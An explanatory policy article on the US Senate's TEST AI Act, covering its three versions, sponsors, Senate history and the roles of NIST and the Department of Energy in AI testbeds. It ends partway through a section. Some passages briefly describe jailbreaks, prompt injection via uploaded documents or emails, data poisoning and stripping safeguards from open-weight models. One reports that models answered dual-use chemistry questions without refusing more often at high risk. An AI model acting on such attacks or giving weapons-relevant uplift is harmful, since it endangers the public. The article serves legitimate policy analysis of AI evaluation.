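# The TEST AI Act and joint NIST–Department of Energy testbeds for evaluating AI

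## What the bill is and which agencies it names

The Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence Act, or TEST AI Act, is a United States Senate bill that would direct two federal agencies to build testbeds for evaluating AI systems. Testbeds are facilities equipped for rigorous and repeatable testing. The agencies are the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards body inside the Department of Commerce, and the Department of Energy (DOE), which owns the country's national laboratories and its nuclear weapons complex. Senators have produced three quite different versions of the bill since October 2023, and none has become law.

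The pending version is S. 1633, the U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2025* (2025). It would have NIST run a pilot programme, in coordination with DOE, on the AI systems that federal agencies use. The Secretaries of Commerce and Energy would first sign a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement to work together, so that NIST could use DOE's staff and facilities. A working group of officials, company representatives and academics would then write a public strategy for measurement standards, which are agreed ways to measure properties of an AI system, such as reliability. NIST would build testbeds to try out the strategy and report to Congress after the first demonstration. No version of the bill would require AI companies to submit models for testing or stop them from releasing models that tested badly.

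Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico introduced S. 1633 on 7 May 2025 with four colleagues from both parties, and the Senate referred it the same day to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It appears to have stayed there. *TEST AI Act of 2025*, a page on the legislative tracker LegiList, lists no action after the referral, and PolicyRisk's page of the same title still gave the status as "Introduced" in July 2026. No later action had come to light by early December 2026. If the bill is still pending when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and sponsors will need to introduce a new bill to revive the proposal.

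### What it means to evaluate an AI system

Engineers can check most ordinary software against a written specification, but no specification covers every answer a large language model might give. Evaluators therefore have to put the model in chosen situations and measure what it does. The simplest way is to give every model the same set of test questions, usually called a benchmark.

FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a recent example, DualChem, an exam of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built with NIST's AI testing office. Experts compiled the questions, and reviewers with doctorate-level training checked them. The questions are dual-use, meaning that people could ask them for legitimate or harmful purposes. A request for a synthesis procedure, for instance, might lead to a useful material or a harmful one. The exam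 measures uplift, which is how much a model helps a person beyond what that person already knows, and identifies where the model's safeguards are lacking.

Scale asked roughly 30 leading models the questions. They generally answered about half correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Models often recognised a question as potentially dual-use but answered it anyway, and Scale found no sign that they refused more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

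A high score on such an exam would please an agency that wants a chemistry assistant but worry an official concerned about chemical weapons, so someone still has to interpret it. Scale also keeps the questions private, because models learn widely circulated tests, which inflates their scores. This is sensible, but it makes the 67% hard for outsiders to check. Any government testbed would face the same trade-off.

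Results also depend on method: two laboratories can ask one model the same questions and get different scores because they allowed it different tools or a different number of attempts. If an agency compares two products using their makers' own figures, any difference may therefore come from the testing methods rather than the products. The field has not settled on standard methods. As late as 24 November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited public comment on a draft guide to uplift tests ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). Uplift is a small part of what the TEST AI Act's sponsors want tested. The 2025 text also lists reliability, privacy, biased data, the tendency to leak data, and interpretability, which is roughly how far people can understand why a system produces the output it does.

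Exams also cover only the failures somebody thought of in advance, and an attacker needs only one way in, however high a model's average score. The usual response is red-teaming, or structured adversarial testing, in which testers play the attacker, watch how the system reacts and change their approach until they find a failure. NIST (2025) reported in September that its AI testing office, working with the UK's AI Security Institute, had identified security problems in advanced systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers. Both companies then published accounts of the improvements they had made as a result. Finding no problems proves much less than finding some, because the testers may have stopped too early.

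### NIST and its AI testing office

NIST specializes in measurement. Its scientists maintain reference standards and develop test methods, and its staff help industry write voluntary technical standards. Its best-known AI product is a voluntary framework for managing risk, published in 2023. NIST does not license AI products or fine the firms that make them. Its work becomes binding only when someone else, such as a regulator or a purchasing department, requires its use.

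The AI testing office has had three names in about three years. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST, according to a NIST (2025) staff announcement. Lutnick had described the intended approach at an awards ceremony that May, saying of AI models that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. By late October 2026 the office had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name was part of a wider change of vocabulary, which Lawler (2026), in *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, attributes to an effort to shift the public narrative about AI. Most documents relevant to the TEST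 AI Act call the office CAISI.

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the office makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that might threaten national security. It also examines foreign systems for backdoors. NIST lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the risks it focuses on. It does not list nuclear weapons, though its wording allows for other risks.

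The office also has a small budget. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent director, so the head of NIST fills in. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the news agency that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this could politicise the centre's findings.

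Some of this instability arises because a Commerce Secretary can rename and redirect the office without asking Congress. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to put the office into law. The TEST AI Act would not do that, as none of its three texts mentions the office. The texts give the work to the director of NIST, who would presumably pass much of it to CAISSI but would not have to.

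### The Department of Energy and its laboratories

Besides its work on energy, DOE designs and maintains American nuclear warheads, having inherited the organisation that built the first atomic bombs. It does much of its science at 17 national laboratories, and contractors run nearly all of them. Los Alamos and Sandia, both with their main sites in New Mexico, work on nuclear weapons among much else, while Idaho National Laboratory specialises in nuclear reactors.

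The laboratories have some of the most powerful supercomputers in the world, partly because the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992 and has since relied heavily on simulation. They also hold a lot of scientific data. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a current programme, the Genesis Mission, that would combine the laboratories' computers, data and AI tools into a single system.

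DOE also grants the clearances that people need to see information about nuclear weapons design, which is secret by default under the Atomic Energy Act. This asset is harder to copy. Testing whether a chatbot could help somebody build a nuclear bomb requires detailed questions and an answer key that is itself a weapons secret. Even the choice of questions might show an outsider which problems matter. The evaluation therefore needs cleared staff and secure computers, and somebody must first get the model onto those computers. An exam that a private company can write and run on its own premises, like DualChem, will not work.

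This is the best reason for a legislator to want both agencies, but the bill's sponsors give only part of it. Their 2023 summary, the Office of Senator Luján's *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST AI) Act*, credits NIST with experience in AI risk management. It says DOE has the strongest technical expertise in AI of any federal agency and is the only one with the computing and data "necessary to build and test advanced AI systems".

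Training an advanced model takes enormous computing power, but asking a finished model 600 questions, as Scale did with about 30 models, takes very little by comparison. Large-scale red-teaming, with many AI agents attacking a system at once, would need more, so DOE's computing power is still a reason to involve it. But DOE looks much harder to replace for tests with secret answers than for tests that only need a powerful computer.

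The 2023 and 2024 texts of the bill both provide for a classified testbed "as necessary". The 2025 text does not, which is a little surprising, although the access it would give NIST to DOE's facilities might be broad enough to cover one.

### How a bill moves through the Senate

A new bill goes first to the committee that handles its subject, which is called referral. Most bills go no further. If the committee takes a bill up, its members can amend it. One kind of amendment, the substitute, replaces everything after the opening formula, so a bill can keep its number and sponsors while its contents change entirely. The committee then votes on whether to report the bill, which means sending it back to the full Senate.

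After a committee reports a bill, it goes on the Senate's calendar, a list of measures that the chamber may take up. The listing doesn't set a date for a vote, and many bills stay on the calendar until they lapse. Senators can pass an uncontroversial bill by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote, but a single objection prevents this. Debate and a formal vote then take up time that party leaders are reluctant to give. If the Senate passes the bill, the House still has to approve the same text and the president has to sign it.

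The timetable varies a good deal. LegiPlex, another legislative tracker, lists a different bill that the Senate referred to the same Commerce Committee in November 2025. The committee voted in February 2026 to report it with a substitute, and it reached the calendar on 22 April. The Senate later passed it by unanimous consent.

The TEST AI Act has never received a floor vote. Its first version, S. 3162, reached the Senate calendar on 17 December 2024 and lapsed when the 118th Congress ended seventeen days later. S. 1633, a later version, has only been referred to committee.

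### The three texts

There are three texts but only two bill numbers because the committee replaced the wording of one bill with a substitute. As reported by the committee, the U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2023* (2023) contains both the original wording, struck through, and the substitute.

The 2023 text is S. 3162 as Luján introduced it on 30 October 2023. It would have changed NIST's existing legal authority to build AI testbeds by requiring NIST to coordinate with DOE and extending the work to the misuse of AI, including its use in spreading weapons of mass destruction.

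The 2024 text is the substitute that the Commerce Committee adopted in July 2024 and reported that December. Under it, NIST and DOE would have jointly run a temporary pilot programme, mainly on AI systems that federal agencies use or are considering. It also added provisions on foreign visitors to the national laboratories.

The 2025 version of the bill, S. 1633, is now before the committee. It would put NIST in charge of the pilot, with DOE as its partner, and narrow the programme's focus to whether testbeds are a practical way to develop measurement standards for the AI that federal agencies use.

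## The sponsors and the bill's record in the Senate

Six senators have sponsored the TEST AI Act, three from each party. Luján introduced the 2023 text with fellow Democrat Dick Durbin of Illinois and three Republicans: John Thune of South Dakota, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Jim Risch of Idaho. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, had joined them by the start of August 2024. All except Thune sponsored the 2025 text.

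Luján, Durbin, Risch and Blackburn also lead the Senate National Labs Caucus, an informal group they launched in 2023. The caucus aims to find legislation that would "elevate the Labs' visibility" and serve national energy and security goals, according to *Luján, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Improve AI Testing and Evaluation Systems*, from Luján's office. Each of the four senators represents a state with at least one DOE laboratory.

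| Senator | DOE national laboratories in the state | Leads the caucus | Sponsored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luján (D, New Mexico) | Los Alamos, Sandia | Yes | Both bills |
| Durbin (D, Illinois) | Argonne, Fermilab | Yes | Both bills |
| Blackburn (R, Tennessee) | Oak Ridge | Yes | Both bills |
| Risch (R, Idaho) | Idaho | Yes | Both bills |
| Thune (R, South Dakota) | None | No | S. 3162 only |
| Welch (D, Vermont) | None | No | Both bills, joining S. 3162 late |

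Thune does not seem to have explained why his name was not on the 2025 bill. He had become Senate majority leader that January, and party leaders often sponsor fewer bills, so his absence does not necessarily mean he had changed his mind.

### The sponsors' stated reasons

In 2023 Luján made the broadest case for the bill. He said that AI systems can produce inaccurate or biased data and that adversaries can attack or misuse them. He wanted government testbeds to draw on the laboratories' talent to address both problems. Durbin thought testing would help the government work out what oversight AI needs. Risch worried about "malevolent actors" exploiting the technology. Blackburn wanted NIST and the laboratories to work together to make federal agencies' AI systems more trustworthy and to train an AI workforce.

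Thune talked about what AI could do for health care, farming and logistics, and said the bill would "help bolster AI capabilities and tools". He didn't mention risk, but he did support some AI rules. In the Office of Senator John Thune's *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (2024), he called for some "basic rules of the road" along with limits on government intervention. He was applauding another bill of his own, which went considerably further than the TEST AI Act. It would have made developers of certain AI systems meet federal testing standards, with fines for some violations.

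By 2025 the bill's text had changed completely twice, but Luján, Durbin and Risch largely repeated their earlier statements. Blackburn's changed more: she had talked about federal agencies' systems when the text dealt at length with misuse, and she talked about preventing misuse after the text had narrowed to agencies' systems. I would therefore treat these statements as evidence of why the senators like testbeds, but as weak evidence of what they think any particular version would do.

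 Welch, new to the sponsors' statements in 2025, emphasised federal support for university research into what AI can do.

The 2025 bill also had an outside supporter, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which MeriTalk (2025) describes as a nonprofit that advocates on emerging technology policy. Its president, Brad Carson, said that organisations were using AI in high-stakes settings "without independent oversight or clear standards", and that federal evaluation capacity would help. The bill would solve only part of the problem Carson describes. For instance, it would not give anyone the power to inspect a hospital's or a bank's AI system.

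### Local interest and national security

A sceptic could argue, with some evidence, that the bill is a way to bring work to the laboratories. The caucus exists partly to promote them. Luján's office said he had spent several months developing the bill in talks with NIST, DOE and several laboratories, including Sandia and Los Alamos. The laboratories stand to gain work and influence from the bill. Risch praised Idaho National Laboratory in both his statements.

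Local interest doesn't explain the support of Thune or Welch, who have no DOE laboratory in their states. Neither the 2023 nor the 2024 text names a laboratory to host a testbed or sets aside money for one. All four caucus leaders also backed the 2025 text, which reduced DOE from joint leader to NIST's partner. Senators who cared only about winning work for their laboratories would presumably have resisted that change.

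The security rationale has better support in the early texts of the bill than in the 2025 text now pending. The 2023 text provided for yearly assessments of the risks of AI misuse. The 2025 text dropped the classified testbed, the part of the work for which DOE is hardest to replace.

Both motives probably mattered. A senator whose state has a weapons laboratory has reason to learn what the laboratory can do and to want it to have work.

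### The committee vote of July 2024

The bill's markup, the meeting at which a committee amends bills and votes on them, came nine months after the bill was introduced on 30 October 2023. Policy disagreements and scheduling conflicts had delayed the meeting several times, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024). Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, had filed dozens of amendments to the bills on the agenda. One would have imposed a ten-year moratorium on regulations drawn from Biden administration AI policies and replaced the whole text of the Future of AI Innovation Act, a broader bill that would have put NIST's AI testing office into law.

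Cruz argued at the markup that several of the AI bills would push the United States towards European-style regulation, according to DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024). The committee rejected the Republican amendments, mostly along party lines. Neither account names the TEST AI Act as one of the bills Cruz criticized.

Luján and Thune had prepared a substitute for their own bill. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024) shows that on 31 July members approved S. 3162 by voice vote, in a block of 24 bills on various subjects. The clerk doesn't record names in a voice vote, so we can't tell whether anyone dissented. A bill to create a national AI research resource went to a recorded vote at the same meeting and passed 19–7. MeriTalk called the TEST AI Act one of the day's "largely uncontroversial" AI bills, and no company or advocacy group appears to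 have opposed it publicly.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (December 2024) found that S. 3162 would impose no mandates on companies or on state and local governments. The office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, also expected no effect on revenues or on direct spending, which does not require an annual vote. It did not estimate spending that depends on annual votes, which would normally include the cost of running testbeds, so the estimate gives almost no indication of how expensive the programme would be.

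### The added provisions on foreign visitors

The text that the committee eventually reported matches the Luján–Thune substitute almost word for word, with one large exception on research security, which means protecting research from foreign theft and interference. The substitute, the U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2024* (2024), covered this in a single sentence that would have made the programme follow existing rules in a 2022 science law.

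The version the Senate printed in December instead has a long subsection on foreign visitors to the national laboratories. It would cover citizens of countries that American intelligence agencies named in 2024 as competitors directly threatening national security, unless they worked for DOE or for a laboratory's contractor. DOE's counterintelligence office would write a policy for assessing the risk from these visitors. If the office suspected someone, it would tell the laboratory what the risk was and, where appropriate, recommend ways to reduce it. Suspects could include visiting scientists who wanted to pass information to a foreign adversary, as well as professional spies.

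The laboratory could ignore the advice, but every three months the Secretary of Energy would report to Congress how many of these visitors each laboratory had admitted, how often the counterintelligence office had given advice, and how often a laboratory had acted against it.

Hardly any of this subsection is about AI. It would apply equally to a physicist visiting a particle accelerator and to someone testing a chatbot. It would also outlast the testing programme, because the bill's seven-year sunset covers only the pilot and the agencies' memorandum of understanding.

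The idea for the TEST AI Act's screening arrangement came from the Senate Intelligence Committee. *DOE Research Security Provisions on Table for Intelligence Policy Bill* (Ambrose, 2023) described an early version in June 2023. It would have DOE's counterintelligence office screen visitors from "sensitive" countries and require laboratories to disclose whether they had followed the office's recommendations. A year later, seven weeks before the Commerce Committee's markup, the Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) set out nearly the same arrangement as the TEST AI Act, including the quarterly reports.

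The subsection would have the Secretary count the advice given under "subsection (e)", but subsection (e) of the TEST AI Act is about the memorandum of understanding. Somebody may have copied the language from a separate provision on visitors and forgotten to correct the numbering.

It is still unclear which senator added the language to the TEST AI Act. The markup record describes S. 3162 as amended, so the committee presumably added it on 31 July. It was in the bill by 6 December, when the Congressional Budget Office mentioned it.

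Congress then enacted a close match through the intelligence bill, which became part of the annual defence law. The president signed that law on 23 December 2024, six days after the Commerce Committee reported S. 3162. The enacted section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence*, names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as the countries of concern. It keeps the counterintelligence office's advisory role and the quarterly reports.

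Some senators had wanted much broader restrictions. Marco Rubio, then vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, had proposed barring citizens of certain countries from all 17 laboratories unless the Secretary of Energy granted a waiver. Congress did not adopt his proposal, as Ambrose (2024) reported in *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries*. It applied a narrower ban to the non-public areas of the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore.

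DOE issued new rules in March 2026 to carry out the screening requirement. DOE's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026) generally requires a more demanding review before citizens of the listed countries can work with certain restricted technologies, and an under secretary or a delegate makes the final decision. An AI testbed at a national laboratory would have to follow these rules whether or not the TEST AI Act passed. The 2025 text has a narrower provision that would bar certain foreign citizens from the bill's working group.

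### No floor vote, and a second attempt

After the July vote, the full Senate seemed able to take up the bill from September, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce approves AI and telecom bills* (2024). But the committee did not report the bill until 17 December 2024, when S. 3162 became number 722 on the Senate's calendar. The Lobby News' *TEST AI Act of 2024* lists no action after that and records that the committee sent the bill forward "without written report". Such a report usually explains a bill's purpose and the committee's changes, so the lack of one partly explains why the visitor provisions are hard to trace.

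No senator appears to have given a public reason for the missing floor vote. The obvious possible reason is a lack of time. DLA Piper warned in early August that the November elections would leave very little time for the AI bills, and suggested that some might be added to the annual defence bill. In *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024), Mintz guessed that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, planned to attach AI bills to must-pass legislation at the end of the year. By the time the committee reported S. 3162, however, the final text of the defence bill had been public for more than a week.

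Lack of time can't be the whole explanation, because on 3 December the Senate passed another bill from the same block of 24, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, Cruz's bill against non-consensual intimate images. My best guess is that the TEST AI Act had no determined opponents, but also nobody willing to spend scarce floor time on it.

Luján introduced the 2025 version on 7 May, and it went back to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz now chaired. Cruz's known objections in 2024 were to other AI bills, and he does not appear to have said publicly why the committee has not acted on this one. The bill has no matching bill in the House, according to LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB1633*.

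## What a testbed is and which AI systems would be tested

No committee report explains what the drafters meant by "testbed", "vulnerability" or "national security", although what NIST and DOE could test depends heavily on what those terms mean.

### The definition of a testbed

The 2023 text would have had NIST establish testbeds, "including virtual and experimental environments", but it did not define the term and left the details to the agency. The 2024 text, as the U.S. Senate printed it, describes a testbed as a "facility or mechanism equipped for conducting rigorous and replicable testing" of technologies. The 2025 text, the U.S. Senate bill now pending, also requires the testing to be "transparent".

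The bill's definition of a testbed is nearly identical to the one in *Executive Order 14110* (2023). President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, the day Luján introduced the bill, and President Trump has since revoked it. The order's definition already included the word "transparent", so the 2024 drafters seem to have removed it and the 2025 drafters to have restored it.

| | White House order, 2023 | 2024 text | 2025 text |
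|---|---|---|---|
| What a testbed is | Facility or mechanism | Facility or mechanism | Facility or mechanism |
| Quality of the testing | Rigorous, transparent, replicable | Rigorous, replicable | Rigorous, transparent, replicable |
| Purpose of the testing | To help evaluate | To help evaluate | To evaluate |
| What testers evaluate | Functionality, usability, performance | Functionality, performance, security | Functionality, performance, security |

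Dropping "help" probably changes nothing. Replacing usability with security matters more because it shifts the focus from whether a clerk can use a system to whether an attacker can subvert it.

Tests of a language model are hard to make "replicable", meaning that a second team should be able to repeat them and get much the same result. A model can answer the same question differently each time, and companies often update a model without changing its name. A testbed would need to keep the exact version tested and a full record of the test conditions.

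The phrase "facility or mechanism" is much looser. The advocacy group Encode's analysis of the 2024 text describes testbeds as mixtures of hardware, software and networked components that supply computing power or simulate the environment a system works in. Its examples vary a lot. Argonne National Laboratory's AI Testbed runs on federal machines, and researchers need credentials or registration to use it. Armory is a package of code that anyone can download to try out attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. NIST's Dioptra is a software platform for evaluating how secure and reliable models are.

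A newer NIST project, the AI Technology Evaluation, might also qualify as a mechanism. It will grade models in selected areas using exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). This involves the same trade-off as DualChem's private questions.

### Benchmarks, red-team exercises and sandboxes

Biden's order dealt separately with benchmarks, red-teaming tests and testbeds. A benchmark, such as DualChem, is a test, and a testbed is the facility and equipment used to run it: the computers, the stored copy of the model, the simulated office network and the records of what happened. One testbed can host many benchmarks, and a laboratory can run a simple benchmark on equipment too basic to be called a testbed.

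Red-teaming is somewhat at odds with the demand for replicable testing, because good attackers improvise and two teams will rarely try the same things in the same order. A testbed can record successful attacks and replay them against the next version of the system. It can also standardize the conditions of the exercise, which now vary widely. Encode points out that "red-teaming" may mean giving a varied group of experts unlimited time and full access to a model at one company, and running a single crowdsourced round through the public interface at another.

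A testbed also differs from a regulatory sandbox, though people confuse the two. In a sandbox, a regulator lets a company try a new product for a limited time under supervision, usually with some rules relaxed, and learns how the product behaves with real customers. The TEST AI Act would not relax any rules, and NIST has no rules of its own to waive.

### Can a classified testbed be transparent?

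No version of the bill both provides for a classified testbed, as the 2024 text does, and requires transparency, as the 2025 text does. The drafters may have seen a conflict between the two, though none appears to have said so publicly. The conflict could still arise under the 2025 text if NIST used its access to DOE's facilities to run tests with secret questions.

If "transparent" means that the public can inspect the questions and results, a classified testbed is not transparent, but neither are DualChem and many other good tests of dangerous abilities. Under a more workable reading, NIST would publish the method but keep the content secret. Outsiders could learn how many attempts a model had, what tools it could use and how experts marked its answers. A second laboratory with cleared staff could repeat the whole test, so a secret test could still be replicated, though only by a few people.

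*Executive Order 14409* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed in June, set up a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Two contributors to *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) raised concerns about this secrecy. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, a former White House adviser, thought that secret criteria would make it harder for government and industry to develop shared expectations. Steven Tiell warned that Congress, local governments and the operators of critical infrastructure would have to act on assessments they could not check for themselves.

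The rest of the 2025 text suggests openness in the ordinary sense. People from government, companies and universities would review the test results, which would be difficult if most of them lacked clearances. Senator Durbin's office (2025) also promised a "transparent and collaborative approach" when the sponsors introduced the bill. A classified testbed could meet the definition in a weak sense, but it would fit poorly with the surrounding provisions.

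### Red-teaming and blue-teaming

Only the 2024 text defines these terms. It defines red-teaming as "structured adversarial testing efforts" of an AI system. Biden's order had a longer definition, with examples of what testers might look for, including harmful or discriminatory outputs, unexpected behaviour and risks from misuse. The bill leaves out these examples, so its definition doesn't cover what testers are trying to find.

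Under the 2024 definition, a red team could try a broad range of attacks. It might poison the data from which a model learns, or steal the model itself. Once people are using the system, it might try a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get around the model's safeguards, or prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email.

Under the bill's wording, a blue team would evaluate a system's weaknesses and suggest fixes to organisations that need "an independent technical review" of the system's security. This is closer to consulting than to the usual meaning of blue-teaming, which is defending against a simulated attack. Encode reads the bill in the usual sense, describing staff who watch network traffic and system logs to respond to attackers.

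The difference probably comes from an older source. NIST's computer security glossary gives more than one meaning for *blue team*. One is the group that defends an organisation against mock attackers. Another is a group that evaluates a customer's network and suggests fixes. The 2024 definition follows this second meaning almost word for word, but replaces the network with an AI system.

For a federal agency, the consultancy version may be more useful. If a red team gets a chatbot to reveal personal records, the agency needs someone to work out whether to change the model, restrict the records it can access or stop using it for that job. Encode thought the bill's attention to blue-teaming was unusual, and found about 4,080 results for "red-teaming AI" on Google Scholar against 140 for "blue-teaming AI". Search counts are a crude measure, particularly since many researchers work on AI defences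 without using the term.

The 2025 text mentions neither red-teaming nor advice to system owners. NIST could still use red-teaming to measure security, one of the properties the text lists, but the advice has no obvious replacement.

### From misuse to measurement

The purpose of the testbeds changed more than their definition did. Under the 2023 text, they would have been used to support the development of "guardrails" (safeguards against harmful behaviour), examine the risks of misuse, and look for conditions that could make a system fail or leave it open to attack. The agreement between the agencies would have supported yearly assessments of misuse risk and work to prevent misuse, "particularly in but not limited to weapons of mass destruction proliferation".

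The 2024 text omits the word "misuse", the guardrails and the yearly assessments. The testbeds would instead have supported standards for dealing with cyber, data and network vulnerabilities that could create substantial risks to critical infrastructure or national security. The text still lists the spread of weapons of mass destruction as an example of such a risk. The agencies would also have worked to make the government's own AI systems more reliable and secure.

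The distinction between misuse and vulnerability affects what a tester does. Suppose a person asks a chatbot for help with a nerve agent and it gives a correct answer. A tester studying misuse would try to find out how much closer the answer has brought that person to a weapon, while one studying vulnerabilities would first try to find out whether the person got around a safeguard, and if so, how.

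By 2025 the pilot's immediate product was no longer a finding about any system's safety. It was a set of measurement standards, and the working group's strategy would have to consider eight properties:

- reliability
- performance
- capability
- interpretability
- security, including a system's tendency to leak data
- privacy
- data bias
- the limits within which a system is suitable for use

NIST would build testbeds, try out ways of measuring such properties, have outsiders review the results, and then repeat the process. The list of properties is open-ended, so the working group could add others. Weapons, misuse, critical infrastructure and national security do not appear in the text of the bill, although Senator Durbin's office gave protecting national security as one of the bill's aims.

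This change is defensible because officials judging whether a model is too dangerous, or too unreliable for a benefits office, need measurements that other laboratories can reproduce. Without them, a yearly risk assessment may be little more than a collection of expert opinions. But agreeing on how to measure a danger before measuring it takes time, and models change within months, so the programme may report on systems that few people still use.

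### Whose AI systems?

All three texts use the U.S. Code's definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by people and make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". This definition is broad enough to include a spam filter, so the programme's limits come mainly from other provisions.

The 2023 text would have supported agencies that develop or test AI for their own use, as well as agencies "conducting Federal oversight of commercial uses" of AI. Senator Luján's office described the bill as improving "commercial and federal AI systems" and, in a 2023 statement, referred to assessing AI "across sectors". For example, a health regulator might have used a testbed to examine a diagnostic product that no federal agency used.

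Under the 2024 text, the pilot's "primary focus" is systems that agencies use or are evaluating for future use. This wording allows other work, but the text doesn't indicate how much.

The pilot in the 2025 text concerns AI systems "used by Federal agencies", without the earlier qualification about primary focus. A later provision on building testbeds refers to standards for evaluating AI systems "to be used by Federal agencies". The quoted phrase could describe the systems, which would bring in products that agencies plan to buy, or the standards, which would leave open whose systems NIST could test. The sponsors probably meant the systems, since that matches the rest of the bill.

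The testbed work could extend beyond federal use. The working group's strategy is not limited to it, and in its report to Congress, NIST would recommend how to continue the work for "multiple applications". Senator Durbin's office said the bill would lay the groundwork for broader national standards. Private companies could adopt a good method for measuring data leaks even if they sold nothing to the government.

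#### No duty to submit a model

None of the texts would require a developer to hand over a model, even one the text clearly covers. They also would not require a federal agency to offer its systems for testing, or to stop using a system that did badly. NIST would have to obtain models by agreement, by buying ordinary access, or by downloading freely available ones.

Ordinary access is often enough to check whether a chatbot gives accurate answers, but finding out what a model could do without its safeguards usually takes the developer's help. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that developers frequently gave CAISI models whose safeguards they had reduced or removed. They did so voluntarily, and the TEST AI Act would not require them to continue.

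The Trump administration has taken the same voluntary approach. Its June 2026 order rules out using the hacking tests as a basis for mandatory licensing, and the framework that followed in August invites but does not require AI companies to take part (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Because testing is voluntary, a developer in a hurry might release a model without waiting for the government, as deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues noted in June.

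Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee when it reported S. 3162, now favours stronger testing requirements. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) described her October proposal, which would require continuous testing of the most advanced models by the government and outside groups. Independent auditors would check that developers met NIST's standards. The proposal has no legislative text yet, and a committee aide said the penalties were still to be worked out. The TEST AI Act would also rely on NIST, but it is far from a testing mandate.

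### Four systems under the three texts

Four example systems illustrate the differences. The first is a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) that no agency uses or is considering. The second is a chatbot that an agency has bought to answer questions from the public. The third is a biological design model that proposes new proteins for researchers at a private university. The fourth is an open-weight model from a foreign company, which an agency is reviewing but has not adopted. Anyone can download the numbers that make an open-weight model work and run the model on their own computers.

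| System | 2023 text | 2024 text | 2025 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model no agency uses | Covered | Permitted, but outside the primary focus | Outside the pilot |
| Chatbot an agency has bought | Covered | Within the primary focus | Covered |
| Biological design model at a university | Covered, including for misuse | Permitted, but outside the primary focus | Outside the pilot |
| Open-weight foreign model under agency review | Covered | Within the primary focus | Unclear |

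The purchased chatbot is the easy case. Under the 2023 text, NIST might have examined why it fails and whether people could misuse it. Under the 2024 text, testers might attack the chatbot, perhaps by hiding instructions in a document that a member of the public uploads, and then advise the agency on a fix. Under the 2025 text, NIST would be more interested in whether two laboratories get the same result when they measure the chatbot's error rate or its tendency to leak data. The agency would learn something about its chatbot, but the main product would be a measurement standard.

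For the frontier model, the 2023 text is the most useful. It would let NIST and DOE study possible misuse before any agency became a customer, provided the developer cooperated. The 2025 text would leave the model out of the pilot until an agency started using it or, on the more generous reading, planned to. That rule is better suited to helping agencies buy and run AI sensibly than to addressing catastrophic misuse, because a criminal can use a commercial model whether or not the government has bought it.

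The biological design model probably meets the statutory definition of AI. It makes predictions and recommendations, so it fits the core of the definition quite well, although the statute also describes AI systems as perceiving real and virtual environments, which is an odd description of software that reads protein sequences. Whether the model would be tested depends more on who uses it. If a government health laboratory adopted it, it would fall within the primary focus of the 2024 text and within the 2025 pilot, even though it would be no more or less dangerous than before. NIST could then measure how well it designs proteins and where its predictions stop being reliable. Only the 2023 text expressly directs attention to whether someone could use it to design a toxin.

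An agency reviewing the foreign model would have the least trouble with access, since testers could download it and remove its safeguards without the company's help. The 2024 text explicitly covers this case, because the model is under evaluation for future use. Whether the 2025 text covers it depends on the ambiguous phrase "to be used", and perhaps on whether the agency has decided to adopt the model. It would be unfortunate if NIST had to wait for that decision, because a test is most useful before the agency commits. None of the texts excludes foreign systems. The 2025 text bars citizens of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran from the working group, but it does not bar models made in those countries from the testbeds.

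### Is knowledge of weapons a "vulnerability"?

The classified testbed in the 2024 text would deal with "cybersecurity, data, and network vulnerabilities" that could create risks "such as weapons of mass destruction proliferation". It is hard to tell whether this covers a model that simply contains a lot of information about weapons.

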